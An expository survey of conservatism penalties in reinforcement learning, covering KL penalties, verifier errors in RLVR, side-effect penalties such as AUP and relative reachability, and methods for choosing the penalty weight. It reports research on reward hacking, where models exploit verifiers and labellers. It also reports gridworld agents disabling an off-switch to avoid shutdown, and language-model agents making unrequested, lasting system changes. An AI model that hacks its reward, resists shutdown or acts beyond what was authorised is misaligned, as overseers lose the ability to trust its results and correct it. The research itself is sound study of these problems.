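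*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the last step to reduce abstentions. When every round has failed, the algorithm randomly either abstains or returns one of the candidates it had rejected. Both methods filter finished responses, whereas the pessimistic imitator would learn from a person and serve as the reference during training. Both methods also depend on some of the models being safe, so they would miss a fault that all the models share.

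### Distance without direction

Even with a trustworthy reference and no extreme rewards, KL divergence limits only how much behaviour changes. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study this limitation for verifiable rewards. They assume that the verifier, the program that checks responses, accepts every correct response but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Correct responses and hacks both earn a reward of 1, so the training objective does not distinguish between them.

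Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to the square root of half the KL divergence. At 0.02 nats, the probability of a hack can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points. This is reassuring only if the reference rarely hacks. At that distance, the hack rate can rise to about 0.3% if the reference hacks once in a million responses, and to about 39% if it hacks 30% of the time.

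Such a small distance also leaves little room for improvement. Moya and colleagues show that when training starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient, the KL divergence never exceeds (1 − a)/β, where a is the initial share of accepted responses. If that share is 60%, β has to be 20 to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.02 nats. At that weight, the optimal policy raises the share of accepted responses only from 60% to about 61%. At β = 0.001, which is closer to common practice, the bound is 400 nats, and Pinsker's inequality gives no useful guarantee above 2 nats.

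The penalty does have one helpful effect. At the exact optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the reference policy. If correct responses and hacks earn the same reward, a model that starts with 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% rejected responses would approach 50% correct and 50% hacks as the penalty weight β falls. Hacking still becomes more common, but hacks do not replace correct responses.

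Real training can end up far from that optimum. Moya and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

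They identify two reasons why hacks can become more common relative to correct answers that earn the same reward. Hacks that are already common contribute more to each update, which can make them more common still. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may also favour hacks even more, because the same parameters affect all three.

Moya and colleagues prove that nothing computed from the policy and the verifier alone can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. Two worlds could have the same verifier, but with the accepted responses that are correct in one being hacks in the other, and vice versa. Training produces the same records in both worlds, so a penalty based only on those records makes the same updates in both. An update that reduces hacks in one world therefore reduces correct responses in the other. This limit applies to a KL penalty unless the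 choice of reference carries information about which responses are correct. The first premise of the safety argument matters so much because knowing that the reference rarely hacks would provide such information.

Moya and colleagues supply the missing information by auditing accepted responses to check whether they are correct. Their method lowers the probability of the hacks that the audits find. It also removes the part of each correction that would change how fast the overall acceptance rate grows, so probability taken from hacks goes to correct answers. On the digit task, correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits in this test always gave the right label, which is easy for digit replacement but much harder for the open-ended responses that people use RLHF to improve.

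## Penalising side effects

A side-effect penalty measures how much an agent changes the world, whereas a penalty on distance from a reference policy measures how unusual the agent's behaviour is. The two can differ, because an agent can do serious damage while acting much as usual, or act very unusually without harming anything. Side-effect penalties are meant for rewards that omit something the designer cares about. For example, if a designer rewards a robot only for carrying a box across a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path, the robot loses no reward by breaking the vase.

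Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most proposals in one form:

reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

where d measures how far apart the two states are. Besides λ, the designer has to choose the baseline and the measure.

### What to compare the world with

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a sushi restaurant in a gridworld. A conveyor belt carries a dish towards a diner while the agent walks to a goal square. Once the diner eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. This failure is called interference, because the agent prevents a change that would otherwise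 have happened.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty, which is called offsetting.

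The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is therefore penalised only once for rescuing the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after it is dropped from a tall building, designers simulate what would follow from each option if the agent then did nothing.

A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from the current state can still fail to make an agent prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. The wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default, so closing the door does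 not cancel the earlier penalty. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, closing the door adds a further penalty.

The 2020 paper therefore goes back to inaction from the start. Continuing to reward the agent while its task stays done can stop it from undoing the task, but Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They also point out that doing nothing is unsafe for an agent driving a car on a motorway.

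### Relative reachability

Some earlier penalties measured only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Under such a penalty, an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette receives the maximum penalty for the first egg, and no further penalty if it then sets the kitchen on fire.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, depends on the size of the change. It is

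the average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

where R(x, s) is the expected value of γ^N, and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s. If s is out of reach, R is zero. At γ = 1 the measure is the share of states that the agent has put out of reach. For example, if the baseline can lead to all of 100 states, breaking the eggs might rule out 5 of them and the fire 90, for penalties of 0.05λ and 0.9λ. At lower values of γ, the agent also pays for making states slower to reach.

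### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The hope is that an action which hinders many of them, such as breaking expensive equipment, would also hinder what the designers really want.

Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return the agent could earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. If ∅ means doing nothing, attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the task reward R(s, a) with

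R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

where both sums run over the auxiliary goals. The denominator is the scaling term. It is the total value the agent could attain after doing nothing, and it turns the change into a fraction of that total. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten therefore leaves the penalty unchanged. A designer who multiplies the task reward by ten still has to multiply λ by ten.

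Suppose a robot can walk around a vase or take a shortcut that earns 0.3 extra reward but breaks the vase. Walking around leaves the total attainable value at 10, while the shortcut cuts it to 4. The scaled penalty for the shortcut is λ × |4 − 10|/10, or 0.6λ, so the robot avoids the shortcut when λ exceeds 0.5.

An action that raised the attainable value from 10 to 16 would also receive a penalty of 0.6λ. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the agent from preventing its own shutdown. If people are about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises its attainable value. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, penalising gains also discourages useful improvements.

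### Early gridworld tests

In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compared combinations of baselines and measures in small gridworlds. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and an attainable-utility measure both performed almost perfectly in the sushi task, the vase task and a task where the agent could push a box into a corner. For each penalty and task, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Their results therefore show how well each penalty works when someone tunes its weight using the true reward.

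Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds with a reward of 1 for the task, a λ of 0.67 and 30 random auxiliary goals. They then changed one design choice at a time. A tick means the agent achieved the best possible outcome.

| | Box stays out of corner | Person unharmed | Off-switch left alone | Rescued vase not put back | Moving pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
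| AUP, stepwise baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, inaction from start | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

Relative reachability failed two of the five tests because it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices. The penalised agents in the table had perfect models of their worlds, but a version of AUP that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

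When λ was above 1, the model-free agent never reached the goal. Reaching it ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is exactly λ and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ. If the robot in the vase example also earned 1 for a goal that ended the episode, λ would have to be between 0.5 and 1.

### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating patterns in marked places or for removing red cells. Fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on its reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells after the episode with how they would have been without the agent. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

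Their baseline agents received a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, except goal cells. The table shows the results for the task of removing red cells, averaged over 100 test levels. Disruption is a percentage of the maximum possible.

| λ | Static levels: task done | Green disruption | Spawner levels: task done | Green disruption | Yellow disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
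| 0 | 76% | 27% | 76% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 21% | 70% | 23% | 91% |
| 1 | 70% | 19% | 29% | 10% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 12% | 1% | 1% | 11% |

On static levels, damage and performance both fell gradually as the penalty increased. On levels with spawners, even at λ = 0.5 the agent interfered on a large scale, removing the new yellow cells to keep the board as it had been. In a separate navigation task, a λ of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing side effects.

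Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a network to compress screens from random exploration into one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. They raised λ from 0.001 to 0.1 during training. They left out the scaling term, so these weights aren't comparable with the earlier 0.67.

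| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns, easy | About equal | About 75% |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

This was much better than the starting-state penalty in the spawner task, where that penalty usually left the agent with no reward. In the second and third tasks, however, the starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than AUP, though the agent earned somewhat less reward. Turner and colleagues tuned their settings only on the first task, and they tested agents on the levels used for training. With a final penalty weight (λ) of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

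### Tasks that require large changes

A good penalty should allow the irreversible changes a task needs while discouraging others. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues tested this with agents that collected coins in a room full of boxes. Each coin disappears when the agent takes it, so no agent can finish the task and restore the starting state. Their method rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In deterministic worlds, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its current task, so they did not need the true reward to set the weight.

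With two boxes, an agent rewarded only for reversibility caused two side effects per episode, the same as an agent with no safety reward. An agent using the exact version of the future-task method caused none. With a neural-network approximation, which can handle larger worlds, the agent averaged 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three.

These tasks needed only small changes. Suppose instead that an agent earns a reward of 1 for demolishing a building. Careful demolition cuts attainable value from 10 to 2. A careless method earns 0.3 more but also damages the house next door, cutting attainable value to 1. The careful method scores 1 − 0.8λ and the careless one 1.3 − 0.9λ. The careful method beats the careless one only when λ is above 3, but it beats doing nothing only when λ is below 1.25, so no value of λ makes the agent choose it. The agent demolishes carelessly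 until λ reaches about 1.44, and above that it does nothing.

A designer who starts with a high λ and lowers it until the agent begins to work would get the careless method. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent can jump from doing nothing to using a careless method even where a safe weight exists, because the range of useful weights can be narrower than the steps of the search. They expect the problem to be worse in chaotic environments. If walking across a room eventually changes the weather, an agent that predicts this accurately will find a large impact in everything it does.

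### Harms that the measure misses

Lindner and colleagues also describe a chemical plant where the agent is rewarded for production and penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a lot of oxygen and another releases a smaller mass of toxic waste, the penalty favours the toxic one. No value of λ corrects this, because a small λ still allows the plant to release toxic waste and a large one shuts the plant down.

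AUP has the same weakness when its auxiliary goals don't depend on the thing at risk. If none of them involves the vase, breaking it leaves the attainable value at 10 and the penalty at zero. Designers can add goals that involve the vase, but then they have to anticipate the harm, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. AUP also measures only what the agent itself could achieve, so it can miss harm to other people that leaves the agent's options intact. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that distant effects may not show up in the auxiliary values. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, concludes that low impact is hard even to define.

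### Language-model agents

Language-model agents now cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised and counted any other change as a side effect. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as asked but also comment on a linked internal ticket.

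Side effects occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Much of the total came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counts any change a model makes before asking for clarification as a side effect. Among successful runs on unambiguous tasks, the rate was 4.1%. In a smaller test of three models, instructions to ask for confirmation reduced side effects by 52% to 71% but lowered task completion by 13 to 17 percentage points.

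*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes more lasting changes by agents that operate computers. An agent asked to keep something up to date may install a background process that runs indefinitely. Such cases made up 17.6% of those the paper classifies. Another 9.4% involved making files or permissions too open, and 7.8% involved unrequested installations and system changes.

A list of authorised changes avoids having to choose a do-nothing baseline, but someone has to write the list for every task. AUP would not need a list, but it could easily miss many errors, such as forwarding the wrong email, that barely affect what the agent can do next.

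According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied such risks in language-model agents by testing agents after training, whereas the earlier penalties changed what agents learned. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends AUP in theory to agents that see only part of their environment.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a similar penalty when the agent chooses an action, without retraining the agent. They replace the auxiliary values with scores from several overseers, and penalise an action by the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. The penalty weight λ rises after a violation and falls after a safe action, by amounts set to aim for a chosen violation rate.

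They tested this in text-based adventure games, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as overseers. Each overseer judged a different concern, such as harm or honesty. The baseline was the available action with the fewest ethical violations. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps, the results were:

| | Violation rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
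| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target removed about two-fifths of the violations with no apparent loss of reward, while the strictest reduced reward by about a quarter. The method requires feedback after each action on whether a violation occurred. In this test, that feedback came from separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the same model as the agent. Overman and Bayati add that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls only the long-run rate of violations.

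## How the weight is chosen

The best conservatism weight produces the policy with the highest true reward, but designers usually can't measure the true reward during training. In the earlier example with three responses, the best KL weight was about 3.2 because the third response had a proxy reward of 5 but a true reward of −5. If its true reward had also been 5, the best weight would have been zero. The proxy reward, the reference policy and the training records would be the same in both cases, so no formula based only on these can give the right weight in both.

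The records can also be misleading. Lambert writes that an RLHF run can look healthy after the quality of the answers has begun to fall. To choose a weight, the designer needs outside information, such as a bound on the proxy's errors, an acceptable level of risk or an independent measure of quality.

### Taking the weight from a bound

Several of the penalties described earlier come with a formula for the weight. The table shows what a designer needs to know to use each formula.

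| Penalty | Weight | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a confidence interval (Jin and colleagues) | Number of standard errors | Size of the noise, acceptable chance of error |
| Error of a learned environment model (MOPO) | γ × r_max/(1 − γ) | Largest possible reward, and an error estimate that is never too low |
| Variance across reward models (Hahami and colleagues) | 1/(2β) | A suitable KL weight β |
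| χ² distance between occupancy measures (Laidlaw and colleagues) | σ√(1 − r²) | Correlation r between proxy and true reward |
| KL divergence, with a verifier (Moya and colleagues) | (1 − a)/limit | Initial share a of accepted responses, acceptable KL divergence |

The confidence interval is the easiest to use. In the earlier bandit example with 21 actions and normally distributed noise, a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value requires a penalty of about 3.0 standard errors. A 99% chance requires 3.5, and a problem with a million actions would require about 5.5 at the 95% level. The weight depends only mildly on the confidence level. Misjudging the noise has a much larger effect. If the noise is twice as large as the designer thinks, a penalty intended to be 3 standard errors is actually only 1.5.

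The other formulas mostly replace one unknown with another. Nobody can compute r without the true reward, or check MOPO's error estimate without the real environment. The 1/(2β) rule assumes that someone has already chosen β well.

Bounds can also lead to very heavy weights, because they have to hold in the worst case. In the earlier verifier example, the last formula gave a β of 20, which left almost no room for improvement. Rigter similarly argues that worst-case methods in general may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve it in a very unlikely one.

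### Setting a limit and adjusting the weight

A designer may know how much risk is acceptable without knowing how much return it is worth. In that case, the designer can set a limit on the risk and let an algorithm find the weight. The standard algorithm, Lagrangian dual ascent, repeats three steps:

1. Train the policy to maximise return − λ × risk at the current λ.
2. Measure the policy's risk.
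3. Add (risk − limit) × step size to λ, or set λ to zero if the result would be negative.

The delivery robot from earlier can take route A (return 10, risk 1) or route B (return 14, risk 5), with a limit of 3 on average risk. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.15, the robot first takes route B, which is 2 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.3. λ then rises to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, when the robot switches to route A. Route A is 2 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.9 and the robot returns to route B. From then on, λ alternates between 0.9 and 1.2.

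The average return over these rounds is 12 and the average risk is 3, which is the best possible result under the limit. But the robot never learns to mix the routes. If training stops when λ is 0.9, the robot will take route B every time and average five near misses per trip. One remedy is to save both policies and choose between them at random.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models. They trained GPT-2, a small model even then, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of quality and variety in place of the true reward.

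When the researchers trained on either proxy alone, the true reward first rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value at that peak its "proxy point". Their best method keeps the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring both proxies to reach their proxy points. Each proxy has its own weight, which rises when the proxy is below its proxy point and can become negative when the proxy is above it, so that the model loses reward for overshooting.

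This method beat ordinary training with fixed weights when both had ten preliminary runs for tuning. It was also more stable when the researchers trained for three times as long. Maximising the two proxies subject to upper limits did not work as well, probably because training was less stable.

The results depended on accurate targets. When the targets were 10% too low, the true reward rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value, and when they were 10% too high, the model over-optimised the proxies. The right targets also depended on each other, so targets found by considering both proxies together worked better than those found by training on each separately.

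Finding these targets required repeated measurements of the true reward. In a later version, Moskovitz and colleagues adjusted the targets during a single run, which saved a lot of computation but still used the true reward. They suggest that a developer could occasionally pause training to ask human evaluators. Dai and colleagues reused the method in 2025 with a learned reward model as the proxy. They found its proxy point by training without a KL penalty and comparing the results with a stronger reward model.

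Dual ascent also has practical difficulties. Moskovitz and colleagues found that early predictions of future reward were inaccurate and made the weights react to violations that had not occurred, so they used the rewards the model actually received instead. Momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, could also keep a weight high for too long after the model had reached its target. They acknowledge that, as in the robot example, the method guarantees only that the averages of the policies and weights converge, and only under certain assumptions.

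### KL controllers

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used a similar idea in the first RLHF system for language models. They had found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made the results hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

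error = (KL − target)/target, restricted to the range −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

With a KL divergence of 9 nats and a target of 6, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the divergence stays that high for 100 updates, β rises about sevenfold. Because the controller multiplies β rather than adding to it as dual ascent does, β can become very small but never reaches zero.

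The restriction prevents sudden jumps but makes the controller slow. β takes at least 35 updates to double, and the policy can move a long way in that time. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes a run with an adaptive controller whose reward began to fall partway through. It attributes the fall to the policy's large distance from its starting point, which made the penalty outweigh the reward. This reward came from the reward model used for training, so its fall does not show whether the responses became worse.

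According to Lambert, adaptive penalties are older than RLHF. A 2017 version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled or halved β to keep the divergence near a target. Now that most developers fix β or drop the penalty, TRL, a popular library for training language models, has removed its adaptive controller.

Some recent systems still use a controller to adjust the KL weight. *Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about images and videos with tools for tasks such as zooming and tracking objects. Its controller keeps the average divergence near 0.15 per token by responding to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, a standard engineering method called PID control. In a later phase, the model continues to learn from unlabelled test questions. Without the safeguards on divergence in that phase, divergence rose above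 0.4 per token and accuracy collapsed.

A controller can also respond to the reward instead of the divergence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model with reinforcement learning and uses the result to improve a larger one. The larger model earns a reward for tokens that the training made more likely in the small model, equal to the log-ratio of the small model's probabilities after and before training. If the small model reached its optimum, the log-ratio for a response equals the original reward divided by the small model's KL weight, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. A designer who has only the two versions of the small model can't recover that weight, so the scale of the new reward is unknown.

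Feng and colleagues found that the best fixed weight differed between pairs of small and large models, and that a higher reward didn't reliably mean better test results. Their controller raises the KL weight by 1% when the average reward in a batch is positive and lowers it by 1% when it is negative. They reason that a reward far from zero often means the larger model has moved to text where the small models' judgements are unreliable. The designer chooses a range for the weight, 0.5 to 2.5 by default, instead of a target divergence. Crossing that range takes about 160 updates. They acknowledge that the best KL strength still depends on the pair of models.

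A hard budget, such as the cap on total divergence in the silent-teacher experiment, rules out any policy beyond the limit, however high its reward. A controller is less strict because it allows the policy to exceed the target until β has risen enough to bring the divergence back down. It also lowers β whenever the divergence is below the target, even if reward hacking has already begun.

With either method, the designer still has to choose the limit. A budget of 6 nats allows a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives once in 403 times, and whether that is safe depends on the response.

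### Trying several weights

The most direct method is to train a policy at each of several weights, score the policies on something other than the proxy, and keep the best. The scores can come from people judging responses to new prompts or from a stronger reward model.

Research papers often use a large "gold" reward model for this purpose, as Coste and colleagues did. The gold model also supplies the preferences used to train the proxy reward models, so its scores are correct by definition. Developers of real chatbots have no such model. A larger reward model trained on human choices is another proxy, and it may share errors with the one it is meant to check.

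A sweep can select a harmful weight even when the evaluator is fairly good. In the three-response example, suppose the evaluator scores the first two responses correctly but gives the exploit −1 instead of −5. The sweep would then select a β of about 1.5. Training would appear to raise the average score from 0.098 to 0.147, but the true reward would fall from 0.094 to 0.047. Because the evaluator's score for the exploit is not low enough, the selected weight allows too much of the exploit in return for more of the good second response.

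Random error can also make the wrong weight look best. Suppose ten weights produce equally good policies, and people prefer each policy's responses to the starting model's exactly half the time. With 200 comparisons per policy, the measured rates have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will average about 55%. The designer can correct this overestimate by testing the selected policy on new comparisons, but more comparisons won't remove a bias that all the judges share.

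Ziegler and colleagues encountered such a bias in human judges. Their labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. This usually made the summaries accurate, but the researchers suspect that some labellers were checking for copying as a shortcut. A sweep scored by the same labellers could have selected whichever weight produced the most copying. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the people who supplied its training data, because training rewards the model for exploiting their habits.

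It therefore helps to use several kinds of evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, recommends held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. A designer can also discard suspicious runs before comparing the rest. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) tried initial KL weights from 0.2 to 0.4 and rejected any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because higher divergences had tended to accompany repetitive reward hacking. This filter misses reward hacking that occurs at low divergence.

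The best weight may also depend on how long training lasts. After two million sampled continuations, Ziegler and colleagues' policies earned much less than the best possible reward at the same KL divergence, and longer training largely closed the gap. A weight that seems safe in a short run may be too small for a long one, since the policy has more time to find exploits. Moskovitz and colleagues describe stopping early as a simple alternative to a heavier penalty, but it requires new human ratings throughout training. Early stopping is even harder with several proxies, because each may stop being useful at a different point.

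A sweep can be done without an estimate of the true reward. Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight at which the agent still completed its task. In the demolition example, however, this rule would select a careless method.

### Weights that vary during training

A single weight applies the same penalty per unit of risk to every response, including those the proxy scores correctly. Some recent methods try to use a heavier weight only where the proxy or the policy seems less reliable.

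*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trains models that generate images from text, and applies the KL penalty only to the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch that it beats according to the proxy, minus the average share that it beats according to two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.6. *GARDO* also replaces the reference model with the current model from time to time, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the others.

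The table shows their results when the proxy measured how accurately the images displayed requested text. The preference score comes from HPSv3, a model that predicts human preferences and was not used in training.

| After 600 training steps | Text accuracy | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| β = 0.01 for all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
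| β = 0.04 for uncertain images, with resets | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
| Same, with credit for diversity | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The selective penalty with resets achieved almost the same text accuracy as training without a penalty, and lost less than half as much of the preference score. With credit for diversity, it lost none of the starting model's preference score. The fixed penalty still had the highest preference score. In another task, which tested whether images matched detailed prompts, the full method scored 0.95 on the proxy and 9.27 on preference, compared with 0.81 and 10.17 for the fixed penalty. The method seems to offer a better compromise than the one fixed weight in these comparisons, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. A weight between 0 and 0.01 might have produced a similar compromise.

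He and colleagues also report good results on other measures they call unseen. Two of these are reward models that the method also uses to choose which images to penalise, so good results on them are weaker evidence. Like any method based on disagreement, this one misses errors that all the reward models share.

In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) vary β by batch when training models on mathematics. They multiply a base weight of 0.02 by (tanh(x) + 1)/2, where x is the share of correct answers in the batch. This gives a β of 0.01 when every answer is wrong, about 0.015 when half are right and 0.018 when all are right. They reason that a model that keeps failing should be free to move away from the reference, while one that is succeeding should avoid unnecessary changes.

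They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on six mathematics benchmarks, counting a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was correct:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed β, uniform choice of questions | 74.04% |
| Variable β only | 75.16% |
| Choice of questions only | 76.29% |
| Both | 76.70% |

The variable β contributed little. Its gain of 1.12 points when used alone came entirely from the 2025 AIME competition, where the model solved 22 of 30 problems instead of 19, while doing slightly worse on three of the other five benchmarks. The variable β is also always lower than the fixed β of 0.02, so a smaller fixed weight might have worked just as well. Lin and colleagues did not test one. Their rule also relies on the verifier, so it counts any hack the verifier accepts as a success.

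The weight can also depend on the state and action. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) study robots with a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost of unsafe behaviour. Some designers bias these predictions upwards, but this can make them so uniform that the robot can't tell which actions are safer. Bethell and colleagues make the bias stronger where the critic is uncertain, and double its weight where the predicted cost is above average. Their measure of uncertainty resembles the feature-based one for reward models, which is small for situations like those in the data. They also refine the critic's estimates where it is most uncertain.

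The table shows average reward and cost in three simulated tasks. In the first two, a car presses buttons while avoiding hazards, with more hazards in the second. In the third, a two-legged robot shaped like half a cheetah runs under a speed limit.

| Reward / cost | Buttons | Buttons, more hazards | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety critic | 6.20 / 9.50 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 5.71 / 21.82 |
| Ordinary critic | 5.12 / 5.96 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 3.19 / 0.32 |
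| Uniformly conservative critic | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 4.13 / 2.71 |
| Uncertainty-weighted critic | 6.38 / 6.01 | 7.69 / 6.32 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues report a reduction of about 40% in safety violations, which in the button tasks is roughly the improvement over an agent with no safety critic. Compared with the uniformly conservative critic, the new critic had 8% higher cost and 16% higher reward in the first button task, and 3% lower cost and 19% higher reward in the second, so its main benefit there was better performance at a similar level of safety. In the running task, it had the lowest cost but gave up some reward. Costs varied a lot between episodes or runs, with standard deviations above 2 in both button tasks, so the small differences in cost may be due to chance.

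### Checks before reusing a weight

Before reusing a published weight, a designer should check the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model so that its scores for the starting model's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. On this scale, an increase of one standard deviation in reward offsets the penalty for 10 nats of divergence at β = 0.1 and 33 nats at β = 0.03. With an unscaled reward model, the same values of β would set a quite different trade-off between reward and divergence.

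Some algorithms change the reward's scale during training. GRPO, which He and colleagues use, generates a group of responses to each prompt and divides the differences in reward by the group's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.01 magnifies the differences a hundredfold, even if they are mostly noise. GRPO doesn't divide the KL penalty by the same number, so the effect is like dividing β by 100 for that prompt. When He and colleagues trained without a penalty, removing the division raised the preference score from 8.11 to 8.32 and lowered text accuracy only from 0.93 to 0.92. They recommend removing it, although the preference score was still well below the starting model's 9.70.

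Episode length also matters. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 6 nats applied to continuations of 24 tokens, or 0.25 nats per token. Zhou's target is lower per token, at 0.15, but allows a total of 150 over 1,000 tokens. Length can also affect how reliable the reward is. With the KL weight fixed at 1, Feng and colleagues' model scored 48.8% on competition mathematics after training on responses of up to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6% with a limit of 6,000. They suggest that the small models' judgements become less reliable late in long responses.

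Finally, the designer should check whether the reference policy changes during training. When the KL divergence passes a threshold, Ziegler and colleagues' controller raises β, whereas He and colleagues' method makes the current model the new reference, which resets the divergence to zero. In the last phase of Zhou's training, the reference is a moving average of the model's recent versions, so the target limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can eventually go.

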